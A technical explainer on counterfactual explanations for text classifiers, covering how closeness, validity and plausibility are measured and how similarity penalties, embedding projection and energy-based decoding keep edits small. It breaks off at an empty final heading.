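# Keeping counterfactual text explanations close to the original: similarity penalties, embedding projection and decoding constraints

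## What is a counterfactual text explanation, and how is its closeness measured?

A counterfactual text explanation is a changed version of a text that gets a different output from a machine-learning model than the original did. For example, suppose a sentiment classifier, a program that labels reviews as positive or negative, labels "the film was good" positive and "the film was bad" negative. Replacing "good" with "bad" was enough to change the label for this input. Readers learn little from this example because they would expect that edit to change the label. Counterfactuals are useful when the edit is unexpected. If, hypothetically, replacing "film" with "movie" changed the label, the classifier would have a flaw that its builders would want to know about.

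Much of the current work goes back to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which proposed such explanations for automated decisions about people. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000, and the explanation is that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. The applicant can use this without understanding the model's internal variables. Wachter and colleagues borrowed from philosophy the idea of the "closest possible world", the one that differs least from the actual world but has a different outcome. They also noted that a counterfactual describes only some of the facts a decision depends on, so a feature that stays the same may still have mattered. For example, the counterfactual "The film was bad" keeps the word "film", but that isn't evidence that the classifier ignores it.

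### The definition

For text, McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, write the task as an optimisation problem:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

Here $x$ is the original text, $x'$ a changed version, $f$ the classifier, $y'$ the target label, and $d$ a function that measures the distance between two texts. The counterfactual is the text nearest to the original among all those that receive the label $y'$. A looser version, which Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) use in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, requires only that $f(x') \neq f(x)$. The two versions are equivalent when there are two labels, but they can differ when there are more. With four news topics, for example, an edit meant to move an article from sports to business may move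 it to world news instead, which counts as a success only under the looser version.

Nobody solves this problem exactly for ordinary prose. Practical methods look for a text that is close, with no guarantee that it is the closest, because the number of candidates is so large. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, the units of text it processes (the figure is illustrative but of the right order). "The film was good" then has about 120,000 variants that differ in one position and 5.4 billion that differ in two. A review of 57 tokens has about 1.4 trillion variants that differ in two positions. These counts leave out insertions and deletions. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gives this "vast and discrete" space as the reason why techniques made for tables of numbers work poorly on language.

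The constraint $f(x') = y'$ expresses validity, the requirement that the counterfactual gets the intended output. Over many texts, researchers report validity as the label flip rate, the fraction of counterfactuals that meet this requirement. The distance $d$ measures closeness, or how much of the original is kept, which is also called minimality, sparsity, proximity or similarity. Plausibility, or whether the result reads as if a person might have written it, is not in the formula, and most authors add it as a separate requirement.

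Without a closeness requirement, a counterfactual is easy to produce but explains almost nothing. "I walked out after twenty minutes and want my money back" is valid and natural, as almost any angry review would be, but every word has changed, so a reader cannot tell which change mattered. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) measures this problem. The researchers asked large language models to predict, for instance, whether a house would sell for more than $1.5 million, and then to change the description so that their own prediction would flip. Each house had only a few features with a limited set of values, so the researchers could query the model on every possible house and find the true nearest counterfactual. They then measured excess distance, which is how much farther the model's proposal lay from the original than that nearest counterfactual.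 Without any instruction to keep edits small, OpenAI's o3 flipped its prediction every time, but its excess distance on house prices was 42 percent of the span of the dataset. In 46 percent of cases it proposed the largest house available, with four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, which does not show where o3's prediction changes.

A search for small changes can produce unnatural inputs, so plausibility has to be enforced separately. Wachter and colleagues saw this in image classifiers, where changes too faint for a person to notice can flip the label, apparently because the altered image falls slightly outside the space of real images. They concluded that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to describe a possible world as a close one. An adversarial example is also a small edit that flips the output, but its maker wants the true label to stay the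 same, whereas a counterfactual may change the true label.

### Tokens, embeddings and language models

A token is a word or part of one. Many of the founding methods explain or use BERT, a language model from 2018. BERT has a fixed vocabulary and splits unfamiliar words into common pieces; "the film was good" becomes four tokens. The model's first layer replaces each token with its embedding, a list of several hundred numbers looked up in a table. Later layers mix in information from the neighbouring words, which produces contextual embeddings. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of "bank", which should have different embeddings in "river bank" and "bank account".

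A model computes its output from the embeddings through a series of smooth operations, so one can compute a gradient. For each number in each embedding, the gradient gives the rate at which the output would change if that number changed slightly. Methods that use the gradient are called white-box because they need access to the model's internals, while black-box methods use only inputs and outputs.

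A language model gives each possible token at a given position a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If "good", "bad" and "purple" were the only candidates after "the film was", with logits of 3, 2 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. An autoregressive language model, such as GPT-2, predicts each token from the tokens before it, so it writes from left to right. A masked language model, such as BERT, fills a blank using the words on both sides. To fill the blank in "the ___ was good", an autoregressive model can use only "the", while a masked model can also use "was good".

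Counterfactuals are harder to find for text than for images because words are discrete. If an optimiser brightens a pixel slightly, the result is still an image. If it moves the embedding of "good" slightly toward that of "bad", the classifier will accept the result as input, but no word corresponds to it. Wachter and colleagues had a smaller version of this problem with a table of data on law students. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but their search proposed values such as 0.3 and −0.4. They fixed the variable at each legal value in turn and kept the solution closer to the original, which is easy with two values but infeasible with 30,000 possible tokens in every position.

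The usual solution is projection, which maps an altered embedding back to a real token, normally the nearest. This can reverse the label change that the search achieved. Suppose, for illustration, that the words lie on a line, with "good" at 1.0, "fine" at 0.6 and "bad" at −1.0, and that the classifier's label turns negative below zero. The smallest successful move takes "good" to just below zero, say −0.1. The nearest word to that point is "fine", 0.7 away, and "the film was fine" is positive again. In *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, Pope and Fern (2021) say that optimisation methods that had worked well in vision were difficult to apply to language because text is discrete.

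### Counting edits

The definition doesn't specify $d$, and the choice of $d$ can change the explanation. Wachter and colleagues asked what would lower a law student's predicted first-year score to the average, given a grade average of 3.1 and an entrance exam score of 39. Under ordinary squared distance, the nearest counterfactual cut the grade average to 1.5 and lowered the exam score only to 38.4. After they scaled each variable by its spread in the data, the nearest counterfactual had a grade average of 3.0 and an exam score of 34, so the main change was now in the exam score rather than the grades.

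The simplest measure of closeness for text is the share of tokens changed. Pope and Fern used it to test CLOSS, their method for swapping tokens until the classifier's label changes. When explaining the BERT-like classifier RoBERTa on short film reviews averaging 57 words, CLOSS changed 3.1 percent of tokens, or roughly two per review. HotFlip, an older gradient-based method that they tuned for the comparison, changed 5.1 percent. Both averages cover only the reviews on which the method succeeded, which can make a method that often fails look better than it is. BAE, an adversarial method in the same comparison, changed 4.6 percent of tokens but failed on 69 percent of the reviews. When Pope and Fern removed the restrictions that kept BAE's edits similar in meaning, it failed on only 17 percent, and the share of changed tokens rose to 5.7 percent. Part of that rise probably comes from the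 average including harder reviews.

Counting changed tokens works neatly only for one-for-one swaps, which is all that CLOSS makes. "The film was not good" inserts a word, so it needs a measure that allows for insertions. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. Kalyvas and colleagues divide it by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from 1:

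$$\text{closeness}(x, x') = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}(x, x')}{\max(|x|, |x'|)}$$

A score of 1 means the texts are identical. Edits can be counted in words or characters, and the choice can change which of two counterfactuals is closer to the original. Changing "the film was good" to "the film was bad" takes one word edit over four words, for a closeness of 0.75. In characters, it takes three edits (g becomes b, one o becomes a, and the other o is deleted) over a length of 17, counting spaces, for 0.82. "The film was not good" needs one inserted word over five words, for 0.80, or four inserted characters over 21, for 0.81. The negated sentence is therefore closer to the original than the "bad" version only when edits are counted in words.

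| Counterfactual of "the film was good" | Word-level similarity | Character-level similarity | BLEU (single words and pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the film was bad | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| the film was awful | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| the film was not good | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.63 |

The row for "awful" shows a second oddity. Measured in characters, "awful" is much farther from "good" than "bad" is, only because it is longer and shares no letter with "good". Counting changed words instead avoids this, but treats every replacement as equally large.

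Length distorts both versions, because one changed word is a quarter of a four-word sentence but only about half a percent of a 180-word review. *CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023) used normalised edit distance, where lower means closer, to score counterfactuals that people had written by hand. The human edits scored 0.14 on film reviews of about 184 tokens and 0.42 on a dataset of short sentence pairs, averaging seven or eight tokens. Because the texts differ so much in length, the higher score doesn't show that the second group of people edited more freely, and a closeness score means little unless the typical length of the texts is also given.

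The last column of the table uses BLEU, a measure from machine translation. BLEU computes the fraction of n-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive tokens) in the new text that also occur in the reference, here the original. It then takes the geometric mean of these fractions over several values of $n$ and penalizes texts that are too short. For "the film was bad", three of four single words and two of three pairs match, and the geometric mean of 3/4 and 2/3 is 0.71. The negated sentence matches on four of five words but only two of four pairs, because the inserted "not" separates "was" from "good". BLEU normally runs up to $n = 4$. Neither sentence shares a four-word run with the original, so both would score zero. Evaluators of single sentences therefore use a smoothed variant.

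Papers differ on whether a higher or lower BLEU score against the original is better. Pope and Fern report the score as evidence that little has changed. *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness* (2022) uses it to measure diversity, so lower scores are better.

### Comparing meanings

Counting words misses paraphrase. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, give the reference sentence "people like foreign cars". BLEU rates "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second means the same thing. Their remedy is to compare contextual embeddings by cosine similarity,

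$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u^{\top} v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|},$$

which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. BERTScore matches each token of one text with the most similar token of the other. Averaging the best matches over the original's tokens gives recall, averaging them over the new text's tokens gives precision, and the usual score is their harmonic mean, F1.

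Suppose the original is "the film was good" and, using invented numbers, that identical words match at 1, "good" and "bad" match at 0.9, and the best match for "not" is 0.6. Then "the film was bad" scores 0.975 on precision, recall and F1. "The film was not good" has perfect recall, since every original word is still there, but a precision of 0.92 and an F1 of 0.958. Recall therefore ranks the negated sentence as closer to the original, while F1 ranks "the film was bad" as closer. The two F1 scores are also close together, which happens with real data too. To spread scores out, Zhang and colleagues average the score over a million random sentence pairs to get a baseline $b$, then rescale each score $s$ to $(s - b)/(1 - b)$. With an invented $b$ of 0.85, the gap between the two sentences widens from 0.017 to 0.11, but their order stays the same.

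A cruder and now more common approach represents each whole text as a single vector and takes the cosine between the two vectors. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) and *Macro* (2026) measure minimality this way. Kalyvas and colleagues report it alongside edit distance because, they argue, no single distance captures textual similarity. Results from Mayne and colleagues support this. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B for counterfactuals on house prices without telling it to keep the changes small, the average overshoot was 14 percent of the largest distance in the dataset by a simple feature-by-feature measure, and 58 percent by sentence-embedding distance.

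Embedding measures can rate opposites as nearly identical, which is a serious weakness for sentiment tasks. Language models learn vectors by predicting words from their context, so words used in similar contexts, such as "good" and "bad", tend to get similar vectors. Either word can usually replace the other in a sentence about a film. Tosun and Ezerceli (2026), in *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, found while building a large Turkish thesaurus that raising the similarity threshold often failed to keep antonyms out of synonym groups.

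Embeddings of whole sentences can also place a sentence closer to its negation than to a paraphrase. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. One widely used embedding model gave the paraphrase a similarity of 0.82 and the negation 0.94, and none of the nine models tested scored the paraphrase higher. Results were more mixed on a larger set of sentence pairs. When people had judged two sentences nearly equivalent, in 77 percent of cases the models rated the second sentence closer to the first than the first's negation was. For pairs one step down, which people had judged mostly similar, this happened about half the time. Cao infers that the models give topic and syntax more weight than negation. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences that differ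 only by the words "very well" have a cosine similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98.

BERTScore is in the same family and has the same problem. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) review several studies in which scores from BERTScore and similar measures hardly changed in response to negations or antonyms (*This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*). They also tested the standard sentence encoder that Mayne and colleagues used for their embedding distance. On a scale where swapping in an unrelated sentence scored 0.98, a negation scored 0.14 and an antonym 0.07. After they retrained the encoder on negated sentences, the negation score rose to 0.65 and the antonym score to 0.24.

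This insensitivity is partly useful for counterfactuals. Changing "good" to "bad" is supposed to reverse the meaning, and a measure that barely responds to the reversal will still score the sentence highly for keeping its topic and wording, which is roughly what closeness should measure. A better encoder in Anschütz's sense would be a worse closeness measure for sentiment, since it would heavily penalize the change the search has to make. However, a cosine of 0.95 between original and counterfactual is evidence only that the subject is still the same film, and can't be used to tell whether the opinion of it has changed.

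### Perplexity as a stand-in for plausibility

Asking people whether a sentence sounds natural is slow and expensive, so most papers ask a language model. Perplexity measures how poorly an autoregressive model predicts the text:

$$\text{PPL}(x') = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})\right)$$

$n$ is the number of tokens, and $p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives the $i$-th token after the ones before it. Lower perplexity is better. If a model gives the four tokens of "the film was bad" probabilities of 0.1, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.2, the sentence's perplexity is 6.7. If the last word is instead "purple", with a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity rises to 44.7. These numbers are illustrative; GPT-2's values for real short sentences often reach the hundreds. One very odd word can raise the perplexity of a whole sentence, and a few odd sentences can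 raise the average of a dataset, so McAleese and Keane report the median.

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, which is not quite the same as how natural it is. In *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024), a program turned human-written biographies into embeddings and back into text, with no other change. The reconstructions had lower perplexity than the originals, apparently because the process had simplified them. When Treviso and colleagues tested their CREST method on film reviews, one setting had a perplexity of 51, against 73 for counterfactuals written by people, but human raters found the human versions more natural. A method can therefore get a better score by making a text more clichéd. Scores also depend on the model used to compute them, and GPT-2, which dates from 2019, is still a common choice in 2026.

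A method can do well on one of closeness, validity and perplexity and badly on the others, so reporting only one can make almost any method look good. In 2024, McAleese and Keane tested five methods on a BERT classifier for short film-review sentences. HotFlip's edits were the closest, with a Levenshtein similarity of 0.86, but they flipped the label only 63 percent of the time and had a median perplexity of 653. CLOSS flipped the label 96 percent of the time, with a similarity of 0.75 and a perplexity of 489. Polyjuice, which rewrites sentences with a fine-tuned GPT-2, had by far the best perplexity (139) but the lowest similarity (0.53) and the lowest flip rate (35 percent). McAleese and Keane point out that its fluency came partly from rewriting so much.

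### Where a method can impose closeness

A closeness measure can guide the search for a counterfactual as well as evaluate the result. The search objective can include a penalty that grows with distance from the original, "the film was good", or a fixed limit on that distance. Methods that alter embeddings can also apply a closeness rule at the projection step, to determine which real words can replace the altered vector. When a language model writes the new text, its token scores can be adjusted during generation to favour the original's wording. A method can also edit only a few chosen positions, perhaps just the last word in this example.

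Real systems combine several ways of keeping a counterfactual close to the original text. CLOSS has a term in its objective that keeps most embeddings unchanged, and it narrows the search to the positions that most influence the output. In Pope and Fern's main tests, it never changed more than 15 percent of the tokens.

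## How does a similarity penalty work, and when is a hard limit better?

The definition of a counterfactual asks for the nearest text that gets the target label, and it gives no credit for texts that nearly get it. A search needs some signal before it reaches a valid text. Most methods therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a classification loss, a number that falls as the classifier gives the target label more probability, and add the distance from the original:

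$$\min_{x'} \; L(f(x'), y') + \lambda \, d(x, x')$$

$L$ is the loss, and the second term is the similarity penalty. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the loss must fall to offset one more unit of distance. A common choice for $L$ is the negative logarithm of the target label's probability, which is 0.69 when the probability is one half and shrinks toward zero as the probability approaches one.

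Suppose a search has three candidate edits to make "the film was good" negative. The losses are illustrative, and distance is the number of changed words.

| Candidate | Loss | Distance | Total at λ = 0.05 | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the film was good (unchanged) | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | **3.0** | **3.0** |
| the film was bad | 0.3 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| I hated every minute | 0.05 | 4 | 0.25 | 2.05 | 12.05 |

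The losses correspond to probabilities of about 5, 74 and 95 percent for the negative label. The rewrite has the lowest total when λ is below 0.083, because its three extra word changes then add less penalty than the 0.25 of loss they remove. Between 0.083 and 2.7, the one-word edit has the lowest total. Above 2.7, a single change adds more penalty than the loss it removes, so the search returns the original, which isn't a counterfactual.

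Papers differ in which term they weight. *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* (2023) weights the distance, as the formula here does. Wachter and colleagues weighted the loss, so a large λ in their formula has the same effect as a small λ here.

### Does the penalty find the nearest counterfactual?

Sometimes no value of λ selects the nearest text that flips the label. Suppose a second classifier is harder to flip. "The film was bad" now has a loss of 0.8, which is a 45 percent probability of "negative", so the label doesn't flip. "The film was truly bad", at distance 2, has a loss of 0.6 (55 percent) and does flip it. The rewrite still has a loss of 0.05 at distance 4. The two-word edit is the nearest valid text, but it beats the one-word edit only if λ is below 0.2 and beats the rewrite only if λ is above 0.275, so the penalised search will never choose it.

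A logarithmic loss causes this problem because it keeps falling as confidence in the new label rises, even after the label has flipped. A loss that reaches zero at the flip and stays there avoids this. If the loss is the shortfall from 50 percent, both valid texts have a loss of zero, and the two-word edit is selected for any λ below about 0.05. *ACE* (2025) uses a related loss, the gap between the classifier's output and 0.5, and puts a steadily growing weight on it. As the weight grows, which has the same effect as shrinking λ here, the solution should approach that of the constrained problem.

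In *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations*, Kinjo (2026) gives three reasons why a fixed weight is popular, rather than imposing the constraint directly. The constrained problem is often hard to solve, an exact constraint may have no solution when the model is nonlinear or its predictions are noisy, and the weight can be naturally interpreted as the trade-off between reaching the goal and staying near the input. The same trade-off appears in the cost function of TIGTEC, a method that edits chosen words, and in training that makes a language model favour smaller edits.

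### Choosing the weight

Wachter and colleagues chose the weight by solving the problem with a low weight on the loss, then raising it and solving again until the prediction was close enough to the target. They started each run from several random points because the search can settle in a local minimum. Raising the weight on the loss is equivalent to lowering λ in the notation used here, so the search starts with a high λ. With the first classifier above, λ = 4 returns the original and λ = 2 returns "the film was bad". The search stops at this first success because lowering λ further to 0.05 would produce the rewrite.

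*Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) repeats this process for each loan application. Other work picks one value by grid search, trying a list of values and keeping the best. Searching separately for every input is slow. In tests on images of handwritten digits, *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (2019) reports that the basic method spent most of its time looking for a workable range. Adding two terms, one that pulled the result toward realistic images and one that pulled it toward typical examples of another class, cut the time by 82 percent.

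A heavy weight on the loss can also make the search unstable. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) describes how the objective then forms a deep, narrow valley around the classifier's decision boundary. Gradient descent tends to bounce between the valley's walls instead of moving along its floor toward the closest point.

A single λ rarely suits a whole dataset, because texts differ in how much they must change to flip the prediction. In an illustrative example, a review praises a film in three places and has a loss of 6.0. Changing one of the three lowers the loss to 5.0, changing two lowers it to 3.0, and changing all three lowers it to 0.4. At λ = 2, the unchanged review has a total of 6.0 and the three-word edit 6.4, so the search returns the review unchanged. The same λ works well for "the film was good". Text length also matters if $d$ is the share of words changed,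 because a fixed λ then penalizes one changed word about 14 times as much in a four-word sentence as in a 57-word review.

### Penalties on embeddings

When a method searches over embeddings rather than words, $d$ measures how far the embedding has moved. The squared L2 penalty adds up the squares of the changes to its coordinates. Squaring penalises one large change more than several small ones with the same total, so this penalty spreads the movement out. The L1 penalty adds up the absolute sizes of the changes, which favours moving only the coordinates that have the most effect.

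Suppose each of the four words were represented by a single number, and the search needed two units of effect on the classifier. Moving "good" gives one unit of effect per unit of movement, and moving any other word gives half a unit. Under L1, the solution with the smallest penalty moves "good" by 2 and leaves the rest alone. Under squared L2, it moves "good" by 1.14 and each of the other three words by 0.57. After projection to real tokens, the squared L2 solution could change four words instead of one.

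Real embeddings have several hundred numbers per token, and this exposes a weakness in L1. It limits the number of changed coordinates, but they may be scattered across many tokens. Group lasso fixes this by treating all of a token's numbers as one group:

$$R(\delta) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \lVert \delta_t \rVert_2$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the change to the embedding of token $t$, and $\lVert \delta_t \rVert_2$ is its unsquared Euclidean length. If four coordinates each change by 1, the group lasso penalty is 4 when they belong to four different tokens, but only 2 (the square root of 4) when they all belong to one token. The L1 and squared L2 penalties are both 4 in either case. CLOSS uses an L1 penalty.

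*Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) uses group lasso to find small input changes that make translation and summarisation models produce wrong outputs. Cheng and colleagues write that with an L2 penalty, almost every token's change is nonzero, so most of the words turn into other words. Under group lasso, their algorithm shortens every token's change by a fixed amount at each step and resets any change shorter than that amount to zero, so most tokens stay the same. They also project back to real words at every step and add a second penalty on distance from the nearest real embedding. When they optimised freely and projected only at the end, all 100 attempts to force a chosen keyword into a summary failed.

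The results show that a similarity penalty allows more changes when the target is harder to reach. On 1,000 news texts averaging 30 words, forcing one keyword into the summary worked 99.8 percent of the time and took about two word changes. Two keywords took five changes and worked 96.5 percent of the time. Three keywords took nearly nine changes, and the success rate fell to 43 percent. Both penalty weights were 1 throughout, so the same penalty per change allowed more than four times as many changes for three keywords as for one.

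The edits were also often nonsense. Group lasso reduces the number of changed words but does nothing to make the new words fit. In one edit, "among asia's leaders" became "among lynn's leaders", which was enough to change the word at every position in the summary. On one test set, perplexity rose from 102 for the originals to 352 for the two-keyword attacks.

### Penalties during generation

A language model that writes a new text needs a different kind of penalty, because at first there is no edited text to compare with the original. GYC, from Madaan, Padhi and colleagues (2020), in *Generate Your Counterfactuals*, starts by making GPT-2 reproduce the original. GPT-2 stores vectors for the text so far and consults them when it predicts each next token. GYC leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts these stored vectors so as to maximise what the paper calls the proximity loss:

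$$\mathcal{L}_p = \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \tilde{H})$$

This is the log-probability of the original text $x$ given the adjusted vectors $\tilde{H}$. The optimisation got stuck when it handled all the tokens at once, so Madaan and colleagues reconstruct the text from left to right. They add a token only when the model can reproduce the ones before it, and backtrack if it can no longer reproduce an earlier one.

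Once the model can reproduce the sentence, they lower the weight on proximity from 1 to 0.02 and add two other terms, one for the target label and one for diversity. An invented example shows why the cut has to be so large. If GPT-2 gives each token of "the film was good" a probability of 0.9, the proximity score is −0.42. If the probability of "good" falls to 0.1 so that "bad" can become more likely, the score drops to −2.62. At full weight, this change lowers the total score by 2.2, which could easily outweigh the gain from a new label. At a weight of 0.02, it lowers the total by only 0.04.

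On Yelp reviews, 70 percent of GYC's texts changed label, according to a separately trained classifier. Replacing one random word with a masked language model's suggestion changed the label only 11 percent of the time. GYC's similarity to the original, measured by sentence embeddings, was 0.61, against 0.83 for the one-word replacements. One review, "The wait staff is lazy and never asks if we need anything", became "The wait staff and volunteers are always ready to offer their assistance". The new review is reasonable and positive, but it changes far more than it needs to. GYC's penalty applies to the probability of the original, not to the number of words that differ in GPT-2's output, so a lightly weighted penalty allows large changes like this.

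### Energy functions

A second approach gives every complete text an energy $E$, where lower is better, and samples texts with probability proportional to $\exp(-E)$. The energy can be the same sum of loss and weighted distance as before. Kinjo proves that the text that minimises the penalised objective is then the most probable one. In the first example with λ = 0.5, a sampler would return "the film was bad" 72 percent of the time, the rewrite about 20 percent, and the unchanged original 8 percent. Sampling gives variety, but even with a well-chosen λ it can return a distant or invalid text.

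Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2022), in *Mix and Match*, built such an energy from existing models:

$$E(x') = E_{\text{fluency}}(x') + \alpha E_{\text{class}}(x') + \beta E_{\text{Hamming}}(x', x) + \gamma E_{\text{BERTScore}}(x', x)$$

BERT supplies the fluency term, and a classifier supplies the second term. Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two texts have different tokens. The last term, which the researchers left out for sentiment, compares meanings. The sampler starts from the original, hides one random token, and has BERT propose a replacement. It usually accepts a replacement that lowers the energy. If the energy rises, the chance of acceptance shrinks exponentially with the rise, after a correction for how often BERT proposes each word. In the running example, changing "bad" back to "good" raises the energy by 2.2, so without that correction the sampler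 would accept the change about 11 percent of the time.

Mireshghallah and colleagues tested different weights on 1,000 short Yelp sentences, half positive and half negative. The fluency weight was 1 in all four of these settings.

| Classifier weight | Hamming weight | Tokens changed | Flips the guiding classifier | Flips an outside classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.002 | 4.3% | 5.0% |
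| 100 | 50 | 1.8 | 94.7% | 82.8% |
| 100 | 25 | 2.8 | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| 100 | 0 | 7.1 | 99.2% | 96.5% |

These results follow the pattern of the three-candidate example. Almost nothing changes without the classifier term, and about seven tokens change without the Hamming term. Mireshghallah and colleagues wanted to transfer sentiment, so the outside classifier was the fairer test for them. For an explanation, the guiding classifier is the one that matters, and there the Hamming penalty removed about three-quarters of the changes while lowering validity by only 4.5 points. This is good evidence that a penalty can work well on short sentences with a tuned weight. *GenFacts* (2025) gives similar evidence for time series such as handwriting and radar gestures, where removing the distance term let counterfactuals drift from the input and removing the classification term lowered validity by 18.7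 points.

However, changing one token at a time makes it hard to find a flip that needs two changes when the first doesn't help by itself. With the weights in the table's second row, each changed token adds 50 to the energy, so the sampler has to accept a rise of about 50, ignoring fluency, and the probability of that is around $e^{-50}$. The sampler also keeps the text's length fixed, so it can't produce "the film was not good".

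*COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) changes every position at once. Each position holds logits over the whole vocabulary, which act as a blend of words. The method repeatedly adjusts all the logits to lower the energy, adding some random noise each time, then picks a real token for each position from those to which GPT-2 assigns high probability. To keep the text close to the original, the energy includes a smooth version of BLEU, which rewards runs of two and three tokens that the two texts share.

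Qin and colleagues tested COLD on stories rather than classifiers. They changed a story's premise and asked for a new ending that fit the new premise but stayed close to the original ending. Mix and Match scored 85 on an automatic measure of minimal editing, against 57 for COLD, but scored lower on coherence with the new premise (65 against 73). Qin and colleagues think its sampler got stuck around the original ending. COLD strayed further from that ending, and its minimal-editing score was not far above the 51 for GPT-2, which was not given the original ending at all. Human raters saw a larger difference between those two, giving COLD 1.82 and GPT-2 1.21 for minimal editing on a three-point scale.

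Another problem is that doubling the similarity weight in a system like COLD will not have exactly the effect that the formula predicts. *Principled Gradient-Based MCMC for Conditional Sampling of Text* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2024) shows that COLD and similar gradient-based samplers do not draw texts with the probabilities that their energies define. Suppose "water" and "beer" have equal energy, but "beer" has many close neighbours such as "booze" and "hooch". The sampler may round a point near "beer" to one of these neighbours, so "beer" comes out less often than "water".

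### Adding a threshold to the energy

Supranes, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hate Speech Classifiers through a Gradient-assisted Energy-based Counterfactual Text Generation Strategy*, combined a penalty with a hard limit. Their method, GENES, turns ordinary comments into hateful ones that can help train hate speech detectors. The purpose is not explanation, but the task is the same: change the label and keep the rest. GENES samples texts in proportion to

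$$g(x') = \exp\left(-\beta_1 E_a(x') - \beta_2 E_s(x', x)\right)$$

where $E_a$ is the negative logarithm of the target label's probability and

$$E_s = -0.75 \log \text{BERTScore}(x', x) - 0.25 \log \text{BLEU-2}(x', x)$$

BLEU-2 uses single words and word pairs. This similarity term is weaker than it looks because BERTScore varies little. In the experiment below, average BERTScore was 0.908 with GENES and 0.865 with an unrestricted sampler, while average BLEU-2 was 0.41 and 0.18. With those averages and equal weights in the formula, a rise in the target label's probability from 0.70 to 0.89 is enough to cancel out the whole loss of similarity. BERTScore contributes only about 15 percent of the penalty, despite having three times the weight of BLEU-2.

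GENES therefore rejects any text whose BERTScore against the original falls below a threshold, however low its energy. This wastes many proposals, so GENES steers the language model that writes them. At each token, it shifts the model's internal state slightly in the direction that makes the target label more likely, while a second term keeps the token probabilities close to what they would be without the shift.

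Supranes and colleagues compared five methods on 300 ordinary Reddit comments of 5 to 35 words, all using the language model Flan-T5-Large. The simplest is a prompt with five worked examples. CASPer uses gradient steering alone. Block M&M is a later version of Mix and Match that proposes whole texts instead of single words. The restricted version of Block M&M adds the BERTScore threshold. GENES adds both the threshold, set here at 0.875, and the steering.

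| Method | Flipped to abusive | BERTScore | BLEU-2 | Flipped and similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-example prompt | 11% | 0.941 | 0.56 | 12% |
| CASPer | 61% | 0.852 | 0.12 | 12% |
| Block M&M | 83% | 0.865 | 0.18 | 22% |
| Restricted Block M&M | 54% | 0.894 | 0.31 | 36% |
| GENES | 50% | 0.908 | 0.41 | 42% |

The threshold accounts for most of the improvement. It lowered the flip rate by 29 points but raised the share of texts that were both flipped and similar from 22 to 36 percent. Many of the flips it removed were apparently total rewrites, which are useless as counterfactuals. Steering added another six points to the flipped-and-similar share. Unexpectedly, given its purpose, it did so by keeping texts closer to the original, while the flip rate fell slightly from 54 to 50 percent.

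The last column is lenient because a text counts as flipped if either the classifier or GPT-4o-mini labels it abusive, and because GPT-4o-mini's passing grade for similarity allows different words on a related topic. The "flipped" column is also lenient, since the methods aimed for comments that were abusive, directed at a target and explicit. Only 3 percent of GENES's texts met all three conditions, against 7 percent for unrestricted Block M&M. Supranes and colleagues attribute these low rates to a weak classifier for explicitness.

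The threshold needs tuning, just as λ does. With the label term weighted twice as heavily as the similarity term, lowering the threshold from 0.875 to 0.850 raised GENES's flip rate from 48 to 57 percent, but the share of texts that both flipped and stayed similar fell from 38 to 35 percent. The usable range is narrow, since even CASPer's near-total rewrites have an average similarity of 0.852.

Texts closer to the original were not clearly better training data. Supranes and colleagues added 800 generated comments to a training set of 5,000 and measured F1, a score that combines precision and recall. With comments from GENES, F1 stayed at 0.83 on comments from the same source, rose from 0.70 to 0.75 on a second dataset, and fell from 0.68 to 0.58 on a third. Unrestricted Block M&M scored almost the same, with 0.82, 0.75 and 0.57. GENES was also the slowest method they tested, and it requires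 access to the language model's internals.

### What each form guarantees

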